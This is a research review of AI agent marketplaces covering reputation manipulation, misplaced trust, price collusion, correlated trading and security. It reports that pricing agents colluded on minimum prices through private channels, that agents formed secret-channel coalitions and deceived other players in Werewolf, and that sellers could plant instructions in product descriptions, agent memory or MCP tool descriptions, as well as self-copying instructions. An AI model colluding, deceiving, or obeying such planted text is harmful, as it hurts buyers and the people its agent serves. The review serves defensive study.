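Without a limit, a single rating of 223 lifts B's mean to 93. With a limit of 100, B needs 16 perfect ratings, which bring its mean to (10 × 80 + 16 × 100) / 26 = 92.3. Sabotage takes fewer ratings because a zero is 92 points below A's real ratings, while a perfect rating is only 20 points above B's. Four zeros cut A's mean to (20 × 92) / 24 = 76.7.

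The median, or middle rating, protects A much better because the attacker needs as many fake ratings as real ones. But B has only 10 real ratings, so 11 fake perfect ratings raise its median to 100. A registry that switches from the mean to the median therefore makes established sellers harder to sabotage and little-known sellers easier to promote.

ERC-8004 uses a plain average of ratings, which permits the easiest of these attacks. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero. Limiting the range of ratings would only partly help, because the median agent on each of the three blockchains needed just one more perfect rating to reach a score of 90, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*.

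The study looked for likely Sybil reviewers by tracing which accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding suggests Sybil accounts but doesn't prove it, since a business might fund accounts for many genuine users. But the registry offers buyers little information beyond the flagged ratings. Without them, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have had no rating.

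Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores do not necessarily indicate sabotage, because most ratings on BNB Smart Chain fell between 70 and 80, and automated reviews in that range would lower a good agent's score whatever their purpose. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result, and the sums at stake were small. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments.

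### Making fake reputation expensive

A seller can get around a proof-of-payment requirement by paying itself through fake buyers, losing only the transaction fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments firm Circle, therefore starts from the buyer's own past purchases.

Suppose the office manager's agent already pays a delivery-cost calculator. Another buyer pays the same calculator and also pays a chair seller. Because the two buyers share a supplier, the second buyer's choice carries some weight, and the chair seller earns credit. The size of the payments along this path limits that credit. To gain the same influence, a fake buyer would have to pay real money to the calculator, and the attacker couldn't get that money back because it doesn't control the calculator.

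The researchers used 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that agents made over 157 days through x402, a protocol for buying web services one request at a time. For 23.6% of buyers, their best method gave the top rank to the provider that the buyer later chose, compared with 3.7% for a simple count of each provider's customers. To manipulate the ratings, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for the standard recommendation method, which counts the customers that providers share.

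This is a large improvement, but the method predicts what buyers choose, not quality. It cannot help a buyer with no past purchases, and it assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing suppliers. The barrier is also low in absolute terms, since the average buyer in the data had spent about $37, and 20% of that is about $7.50. A fraudulent seller could make far more than that on one order of office chairs.

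### Experiments on misplaced trust

Reputation is of little use to agents deciding whether to believe others they have just met. Anthropic tested this situation with a "hidden profile" task, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

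Groups running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing and accepting information.

*Consilience* (2026) recounts that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985, and that human groups also talk too much about what everyone already knows. Anthropic found that more intelligent models did better, but in HiddenBench, a 2025 test of 15 models that *Consilience* describes, neither size nor reasoning strength reliably predicted success. Both findings could be correct if the ability appears only in the strongest recent models, as the gap between 36% and 85% suggests.

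*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) studied deception with the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate another player each night. By day, all the surviving players debate and vote on whom to exile. The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

The game favours the werewolves, so that result is weaker evidence that language models are gullible than it seems. If players exiled someone at random every day and nobody survived a night attack, the werewolves would win about 77% of games.

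The players' judgements of individual statements are better evidence. After each statement, the speaker recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. By the published counts, listeners caught 57% of deceptive statements and 77% of their accusations were correct, although the overall figures printed beside those counts are lower, at 48% and 72%. Speakers had marked 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so random accusations would have been correct almost as often. Honest players also came under suspicion, and the Doctor, who protects other players, attracted more of it on average than the werewolves did.

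These figures have further problems. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the models, and they rely on speakers to label their own lies. Even ordinary villagers, who have no reason to deceive, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that these agents could barely tell deceptive statements from honest ones.

A persuasive agent that lies can also make a group of agents less accurate on factual questions. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three agents answered questions, then read one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds before a majority vote. One of the three was instructed to defend a wrong answer. The group's accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40% on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Adding agents or rounds helped little.

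Some of that fall would happen without any persuasion. If three honest agents are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority is right about 90% of the time. If an agent that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both remaining honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time.

The change in accuracy during the debate is a better measure of persuasion. In groups running GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points from the first round to the last on all four sets of questions. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and the other agents came to agree with the adversary less. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that resistance to persuasion differed greatly between models of the same period.

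### Why more scepticism can make things worse

The natural response to these results is to make agents more suspicious. Anthropic tested suspicion by having an agent use reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a set rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the rate of lying increased, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line from Anthropic, fell to 62%.

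An agent could protect itself from the lying scout by discounting any report that contradicts the others. But in the hidden-profile task, the agent that contradicts the others may have the decisive fact, and the same rule would lead the group to ignore that agent. Anthropic concludes that adjusting an agent's general level of scepticism fixes one failure but worsens the other.

Dissent also has to be voiced before anyone can ignore it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which agents that disagree with the majority sometimes keep quiet and state the majority's answer. A correct minority can win the group over only if agents withhold dissent less often than a critical rate:

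c* = γ / (γ + a)

γ measures how much more often visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer than away from it, and a is the rate at which agents that go along with the majority also adopt its answer privately. If both are 0.2, for example, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than half of their objections. If a rises to 0.6 and γ stays the same, that limit falls to a quarter. Scepticism towards lone objectors would also lower the limit, because agents would reconsider less often and γ would fall.

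In experiments with nine models, instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. The benefit of discussion shrank as withholding rose further above the critical rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, voiced more dissent but also adopted the majority's answers more readily, and their groups did better with reasoning switched off. When the researchers made agents built on four models always state their own view, only one model's groups improved, so groups also need agents that are willing to reconsider when others disagree.

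The dilemma is less severe for an agent that judges each source separately, because it can learn to discount the scout whose reports keep proving false and still listen to a colleague with new evidence. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so the two abilities can improve together. But judging a source requires repeated dealings and a record of them, and Anthropic observes that agents currently enter the market with "no reputation to lose".

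### What a blockchain can and cannot verify

A blockchain could supply that record. It is a ledger copied across many parties, so no single party can quietly change an entry. Zhu and colleagues argue that blockchains suit facts that several organisations need to agree on, such as who controls an identity, whether a permission is still valid and whether a payment has gone through. A seller could not delete a complaint, and a buyer could take its record to another marketplace. Programs on the ledger can also enforce a spending limit or withhold payment until proof of delivery arrives.

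The ledger can prove that someone made a claim at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim was true. Under ERC-8004, it holds many empty registrations and unsupported ratings. Users had registered more than 170,000 agents by May 2026, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description with at least one working service. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

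Independent checks could fill this gap. ERC-8004 includes a registry for them, but the registry was not yet in use on the main networks in May. Checking every job may also cost too much. Ramji and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can require a minimum of $1, while the typical x402 payment is one cent.

Permanent public records also create a privacy problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive documents elsewhere and putting only a digital fingerprint on the ledger, which would reveal any later change. They present blockchain as a supplement to other safeguards. A shared ledger is most useful when the traders in a market cannot agree on one operator to keep the records. If they all accept one, that operator's ordinary database can serve much of the same purpose.

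### Research needed

Reputation systems need to limit each principal's influence, however many accounts it opens. SyRA, a cryptographic scheme, restricts how many pseudonyms a person can use in a given setting without revealing who the person is, but it does not show whether that person's agents do good work. A buyer can learn more about conduct from payment histories, but a newcomer has none. No one has yet found a way for honest newcomers to win their first customers that attackers could not easily exploit.

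Buyers also need proof of capability that does not expose a seller's model or its customers' data. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model's parameters, and secure hardware can certify which program ran. Either method could catch a seller substituting a cheaper model, but it would not show that the advertised model is good at the buyer's task. That requires task-specific tests, with results that other organisations can check and that expire when the agent changes. Some tasks will be hard to test this way. Tomašev and colleagues note that a computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research calls for either a trusted agent or expensive review.

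Tests of trust should penalise agents both for believing liars and for doubting honest peers. An agent that doubts everyone can do well in a test that contains only liars, and one that believes everyone can do well if all its peers are honest. A test that mixed liars with honest dissenters would catch both. It could also check whether an agent's confidence is justified, for example whether about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely are true. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) makes a start on this, reporting that when DeepSeek's model was at least 95% confident in a suspicion, it was right at least 99% of the time. But the game has fixed roles, whereas a marketplace has an unknown and changing share of fraudsters. A test for trading agents would need to vary that share and count both the honest sellers an agent rejects and the frauds it accepts.

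## Economics: collusion, correlated behaviour and market failure

A market can serve buyers badly even when every seller is honest and every rating is accurate. The office manager's chairs may cost too much because the sellers' agents have stopped competing. Thousands of buyers' agents may make the same forecasting error and order at the same bad moment. The seller's agent may also be a better negotiator than the buyer's.

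### When high prices beat undercutting

A repeated game with two sellers shows how prices can stay high without any agreement. In this illustrative example, both sellers offer the same chair, which costs each of them $100. Buyers' agents order 100 chairs a day from whichever seller has the lower price, as long as it is no more than $150. If the prices are equal, each seller gets half the orders.

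If the sellers compete for only one day and both charge $150, each earns 50 × $50 = $2,500. But if one charges $149, it takes every order and earns 100 × $49 = $4,900. Its rival then has the same reason to charge $148, and so on, until the price is close to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

If the sellers meet every day, an undercut also has a future cost. Suppose each seller charges $150 as long as the other does, and drops its price to $100 for good once the other undercuts it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is then worth

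2,500 + 2,500δ + 2,500δ² + … = 2,500 / (1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts the others earns $4,900 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping the price high earns $2,500 every period. If a dollar earned next period is worth δ dollars today, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when 2,500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4,900, or δ ≥ 0.49. Sellers that expect to stay in business easily meet this condition, because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much to them as a dollar today.

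More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, because each one gives up a larger share of the market by not undercutting. With n sellers, the discount factor δ must be at least roughly 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight. Slow reactions also make undercutting more attractive. If a rival takes k days to respond, two sellers need δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so a week's delay raises the minimum δ to about 0.91. Agents that check prices every minute remove most of that delay.

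The sellers can keep prices high without contacting each other, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut with one of its own. But the calculation shows only that high prices can last. Prices near cost are also stable, and theory does not predict which outcome a given pair of agents will reach.

Petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) both draw on research by Assad and colleagues into German stations that adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, a single adopter should have gained too.

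### What pricing agents can see

Language models may behave differently from older pricing software, and their behaviour depends heavily on how a seller sets them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first ran a Bertrand market with seven standard learning programs, which adjust their prices based on past results. Most pairs of programs ended with prices near cost, although some took millions of rounds.

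The researchers then gave language models two versions of the same job. Some agents read the full price history every round, including the rival's prices, and posted a single price. When two such agents competed, they kept prices well above cost. Other agents read a summary of their own results every 25 rounds and chose how often to charge each price on a list. When two of these competed, prices fell close to cost.

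To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the features separately in a second market, where the sellers' products differed. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, while the form of the agent's answer made little difference. When agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their written reasoning notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had only summaries and could not see its prices. Agents with full histories sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because they expected the rival to respond with lower prices, the same reasoning as in the two-seller game. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

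*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which small differences in prompt wording substantially changed how much prices rose, although no prompt told the agents to collude.

A marketplace could therefore discourage high prices by limiting what sellers' agents see. This is hard to do because buyers need to compare prices, and a seller's agent can usually read any price list that buyers can.

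### Anthropic's pricing experiment

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand game. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In one version, the agents shared a private channel and started to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. In another version, with no direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

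Anthropic treats both versions as collusion, but the evidence for the first is stronger, because competing sellers have no use for an agreed minimum price. They may well charge identical prices, since competition should push sellers with equal costs towards the same price, here about 10. Matching prices indicate collusion only if they are well above that level. Anthropic does not report the selling prices in either version, so we don't know whether the matching was collusive or how much either version cost buyers.

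### Collusion inside a team

Agents can also collude in work that is meant to be cooperative. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audited teams of agents that scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks, or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. Each task has a score F for the whole team. The researchers say that a group within the team colludes if its choices reduce that score by at least a set amount Δ:

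F(x*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ

x* stands for the team's choices in normal operation and x̃ for its choices when the group deviates. Under this definition, a group that is merely clumsy could count as colluding. The audits therefore also measured "coalition advantage", which is positive when the group's members come closer to their own best results than their teammates do. A language model also rated the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

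In the main test, two randomly chosen agents received a secret channel and no suggestion to misuse it. Across 19 models, the rating for collusive talk rose by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but its interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. Advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions.

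Even the increase in collusive talk needs some caution. In one message the researchers give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and proposes that the two agents avoid duplicating work. An agent that was only cooperating might write the same thing in public. A follow-up with more runs found a real advantage for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

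Explicit instructions had a clearer effect. Prompting the pair to maximise their own joint reward increased advantage in 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of department agents, which had fewer ways to influence the result. Monitoring the secret channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

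### Why more agents may not cancel out errors

Agents can also cause harm together without cooperating. Markets usually benefit from having many participants because one buyer's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. The more strongly these errors are correlated, the less they offset each other.

Suppose N agents forecast next month's price of a chair. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the error ranges around its average, and the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Taking the average divides the sum by N, and therefore its variance by N²:

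Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − r)/N + r]

Only the first term in the brackets shrinks as N grows, so if r is positive, adding agents cannot reduce the variance below rσ². The table shows this for an illustrative variance of 100, or a typical error of $10.

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 37 | 64 |
| 100 | 1 | 30.7 | 60.4 |
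| 1,000 | 0.1 | 30.07 | 60.04 |
| Lower limit | 0 | 30 | 60 |

With a correlation of r = 0.3, the first ten agents remove most of the removable error, and the next 990 remove very little more. The typical error never falls below about $5.50. In a large group, the effective number of independent forecasters is 1/r, so a thousand agents with r = 0.3 are together only slightly more accurate than three independent ones.

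Experiments suggest that copies of one model can behave very similarly. In a software project that Anthropic set up, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Such similarity can do harm even if no agent makes a factual error, because the agents may all compete for the same scarce resource. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different histories and run on different models, but still less than people do.

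### A model of AI-managed wealth

Finance is a natural place to study correlated behaviour because many investors who sell together can move a whole market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent assesses 20 shares, checks the client's risk and trades, and the agents' combined orders move prices.

The correlation between two agents' views depends on three quantities:

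r = (1 − h)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

h is the share of variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models. H measures how concentrated the model providers are and equals the sum of their squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten equal providers. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the correlation is 0.49. The agents then hold only about 2.0 independent views, however many clients they serve. This is the model's monoculture floor. Even with countless small providers, the number of independent views would rise only to 3.5.

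Kohli took some of the model's inputs from measurements and had to assume others.

| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on the 20 shares | Resampled from history | 8,312 trading days, 1990–2022 |
| Largest provider's share | 80.5% | Worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 |
| Agreement between models (ρ) | 0.48 | Earlier research on trading by language models |
| Client-specific share of views (h) | 0.4 | Assumption, varied from 0.2 to 0.9 |
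| Share of the market that agents manage | 5% | Scenario, varied from 1% to 15% |
| Agents that sell when volatility rises | 50% | Modelled on existing investment strategies |
| Agents that halve their holdings after a 15% loss | 30% | Modelled on rules that many funds followed in the 1987 crash |

The figure of 2.0 therefore depends partly on a guess. If h were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same formula would give about six independent views.

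The last two rows of the table describe automatic selling rules, which can turn a small fall into a larger one. If every fall triggers sales that push prices down by a further fraction κ of that fall, the total is

initial fall × (1 + κ + κ² + …) = initial fall / (1 − κ)

This liquidation multiplier doubles the initial fall when κ is 0.5 and makes it five times as large when κ is 0.8. If κ reaches 1, the selling never stops. κ rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the share of agents that follow such rules, and the effect of each sale on prices.

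Amplification in the simulations was weaker than the multiplier might suggest. The multiplier assumes that doubling sales doubles the effect on prices, but in Kohli's main model each additional sale moves prices less than the one before, so cascades fade. Even when Kohli used the simpler assumption, applied the selling rules to every agent and let agents manage a fifth of the market, κ reached only about 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%.

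Agents still made bad weeks worse. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, they pushed the market index down by at least 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These falls were roughly 1.5 to 2 times as large as those caused by a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed clients only once a month.

### Concentration, crowding and market-wide selling

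These falls did not shrink when clients used a wider range of models. Replacing the actual market shares with ten equal providers changed the worst falls by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. An agent that favours one stock usually buys it by selling another, so shared views crowd clients into the same stocks without taking much money out of the market as a whole. The whole index falls only when agents reduce their total holdings at the same time, and the automatic rules make them do so because they all react to the same volatility.

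Kohli concludes that model concentration drives crowding in individual shares but not market-wide liquidation. The evidence on liquidation is good, at least within the model, but the claim about crowding has less direct support. Crowding increased when agents acted more strongly on their shared views, but switching to ten equal providers reduced it by only 1% in the baseline and 5% when agents held stronger views, each with a margin of error of 3 points. Tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced it by 10% and 15% respectively.

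The correlation formula suggests this is because models from different providers already agree so much that ten equal providers raise the number of independent views only from 2.0 to about 3.1. Doubling the client-specific share instead raises it to about six. Concentration matters more if an attacker compromises one provider, because the damage grows with the number of clients it serves.

The most effective remedies also concerned the selling rules. Giving agents different thresholds for selling reduced the worst market-wide falls by 52%, and spreading their orders over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on agents' trading during heavy selling reduced the falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients.

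Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they made the low slightly shallower because they sold early and bought again before the market reached bottom. The agents are therefore most dangerous in sudden crashes.

The simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models, although Kohli set the correlation of their views using research on real models. The simulation also leaves out traders who would respond to the agents. These traders might soften the fall by buying when prices looked too low, or deepen it by selling ahead of the agents.

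### Unequal bargaining

Agents that differ too much create another problem, because the stronger one can get a better deal at the other's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents negotiated without human involvement to trade the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel. In two, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

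Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the advantage may have come from finding better opportunities rather than from harder bargaining.

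A higher price for the bike moves $27 from the buyer to the seller but does not make the two poorer overall. A missed sale, however, leaves both worse off than if they had traded. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, so weaker agents may also cause missed sales.

People had trouble telling when they had a weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. A survey this small could miss moderate dissatisfaction. But if customers really can't tell the difference, they have little reason to switch to a better agent, and competition between suppliers will not close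 the gap between agents. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not clearly help.

Small losses can add up for someone whose agent negotiates often. A Haiku buyer who lost $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year would lose $490, though this applies only where prices are negotiable. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, which could widen such inequalities.

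Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions for shared resources such as computing time, in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency. Their aim, taken from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They accept that even with equal budgets, a stronger agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

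### Should agent markets be separate?

An auction with its own currency is one form of what Tomašev and colleagues call a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They describe such economies by their origin, meaning whether someone designed the economy or it emerged by itself, and by their permeability, the extent to which events inside the economy affect the human economy and the reverse.

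| | Largely sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Anthropic's pricing game | Anthropic's employee market, where real belongings changed hands |
| Emerged by itself | Agents that trade only with each other because they have no easy way to deal with people | Shopping agents that order from ordinary stores |

Tomašev and colleagues think the current course will lead to a large, permeable agent economy that nobody planned. The shopping agents of 2026 fit this description, since they place most of their orders through the same web pages that people use.

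The main argument for insulation is that it limits contagion. Agents act too quickly for people to intervene, and Tomašev and colleagues point to the 2010 flash crash, in which automated traders are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse. If a similar collapse happened in a market with its own currency and limits on exchanging it for dollars, people outside would have some protection. Fraud between agents would also do less harm if the proceeds could not easily leave the market.

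A market fully sealed off from the wider economy would be useless to the people whose agents trade there, because buyers need real goods and sellers want real money. Every connection that makes the market useful also lets losses spread outside it. Insulation is also hard to organise because it depends on the choices of many parties. A company that keeps its agents inside the sealed market loses business to rivals that don't, so each company has a reason to connect even if all of them would be safer if none did.

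Insulation also does little about the other failures in this domain. If sellers' agents keep the price of chairs high, the buyer pays too much whatever the currency. The case for insulation is strongest where losses could spread rapidly, and there a partial barrier, such as the cap on trading in Kohli's model, may be enough. The tightest cap reduced the worst market-wide falls by 59% but restricted agents on 54% of days, while the loosest reduced them by 27% and applied on 10% of days. When Kohli combined an intermediate cap with varied selling thresholds and slower orders, the cap was needed on fewer than 1% of days, so a barrier can be much less intrusive if the agents behind it are less likely to act together.

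### Open problems for research

Regulators need a way to distinguish collusion from lawful adaptation. Two agents might charge the same high price because costs have risen or because each independently follows public prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because it has a specific meaning in competition law. They also warn that auditing the model and its prompt is not enough, because the information available to the agent also affects its prices.

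Reading the agents' reasoning may also fail to show whether they are colluding. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that this kind of monitoring cannot detect collusion between pricing agents, while the audits by Nakamura and colleagues found suspicious messages without a reliable change in behaviour.

A more promising test is to change something in the market and see how sellers respond. For example, an investigator could make one seller cut its price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which learning programs punished such a cut and later returned to the high price. Competing sellers would have no reason to restore that price. An investigator could also hide rivals' prices from the agents and check whether they then charge less. Researchers still need to measure how often such tests wrongly flag honest competitors. They also need to adapt the tests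 to live markets, where authorities may have to rely on price cuts that happen for other reasons.

Measuring correlation across firms raises a privacy problem, because no firm can hand over its clients' trades. Kohli shows that a regulator needs only a total. Each firm converts every client's daily trades to a common scale with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then adds them up. If S is the total for all N clients at all firms, the average of S² over many days approaches

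N + N(N − 1)r

For 1,000 clients, that is 1,000 if their trades are independent and about 300,700 if r is 0.3. The regulator can therefore work out r from S alone. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets firms compute S without revealing their own totals, and adding a little random noise protects individual clients. In simulations with 100,000 clients and strict privacy, the noise typically changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by 0.2%.

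Across Kohli's simulated markets, the correlation between agents' trades explained only 1% of the variation in later market-wide falls. An index based on the size of the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. Firms can compute the combined trades in the same private way. These measures don't show whether agents sold together because of a shared mistake or because they all understood the same bad news, so researchers also need to compare the agents' reactions to that news with those of human investors.

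Finally, experiments need more varied populations of agents. Most of the teams that Nakamura and colleagues audited ran on a single model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that research on algorithmic collusion has mostly studied two sellers, even though theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more sellers.

Whether a language-model agent keeps its price high can depend on its rival. Bichler and colleagues matched one with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent copied the program's price, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum. When the same kind of agent faced a more sophisticated learning program that could see its prices, it lost most of the profit to undercutting and gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. A realistic experiment would mix such sellers in different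 proportions, add buyers' agents that can refuse to pay, and let new sellers enter once prices have risen.

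## Security: how attacks and errors spread between agents

The market failures described so far can all happen without an attacker, but the connections that let agents trade also give attackers a way in, because one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The second agent may treat that output as an instruction, store it as a memory or rely on it as evidence.

Suppose a chair seller wants the buyer's agent to overpay. The seller could hide a command in a product description, which is called prompt injection. It could plant a false note in the agent's long-term memory, such as that the office manager prefers this seller, to influence orders weeks later. Or it could lie about its stock. The lie contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through, and an agent that followed its instructions perfectly would still make a bad purchase.

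Conventional software can usually keep code separate from data. A language model receives both as text and can't reliably distinguish quoted text from an instruction. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a loop: a malicious input changes the agent's reasoning, the agent's next action changes a file or a memory, and the agent later reads that file or memory as fact. In a multi-agent ecosystem, the next agent to read it may belong to someone else.

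The harm from an attack or error depends on what the affected agent can do. An agent that can only read may mislead its user, but one that can make payments or delete files can do damage directly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. In that time, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't prove that an agent ever called the tool.

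### Direct messages

The simplest way for an attack to spread is directly from one agent to the next. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) reviews work by Lee and Tiwari on malicious instructions that copy themselves. A compromised agent forwards the instruction with its normal output, and each agent that obeys it does the same, so the attacker has to reach only one agent. Reid and colleagues add that the wording can change at each step, as some computer viruses alter their own code, which makes the instruction harder for a filter to recognise.

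An attack can also create new connections. Zenity Labs, a security research group, used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new chat connection and answer messages sent through it by a bot that the researchers controlled. A list of the agent's contacts made before the attack would have been incomplete afterwards.

Errors can spread the same way without an attacker. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount an experiment by Hammond and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the original text but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining answers at each step would produce that decline. Current models would probably lose less, but even a 2% loss per step would remove about 15% of the answers after eight steps.

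### Shared tools and registries

A shared tool can affect many agents that never exchange messages. In the chair purchase, many buyers and sellers use the same delivery-cost calculator. An attacker who controlled it could return false costs that favour one seller, or plant an instruction in the text that explains to agents how to use the tool. Every agent that connected to the calculator would read that text.

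Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe several weaknesses of this kind in MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. Agents read a tool's description while they work, so the description can carry a prompt injection. A malicious tool can imitate the name and description of a trusted one. In a "rug pull", an attacker changes a tool after agents have come to rely on it, so checking it at installation gives little protection. A2A, the protocol for delegating work, is open to similar attacks because agents tend to treat agent cards as trusted data. A registry that lists a malicious card can expose every agent that searches there.

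Attackers have already hidden instructions in tool descriptions and used fake signs of trustworthiness to establish a package before making it malicious, according to research by the software vendor Island reported by IT Brief UK.

Reid and colleagues sort defences against spreading infections into three layers, according to who can apply them. The right-hand column illustrates each layer with the calculator.

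| Who acts | Defences | For the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's owner | Filter inputs and outputs, rephrase messages, limit permissions | The buyer's agent can read a delivery cost, but nothing in the calculator's reply can trigger a payment |
| The organisations together, by agreement | Joint exercises with a deliberately compromised agent | Buyers and sellers plant a harmless instruction in a test copy and see how far it travels |
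| The operator of the shared infrastructure | Restrict agents to monitored channels, label data with its origin | The marketplace finds every order that used the calculator after the attack began |

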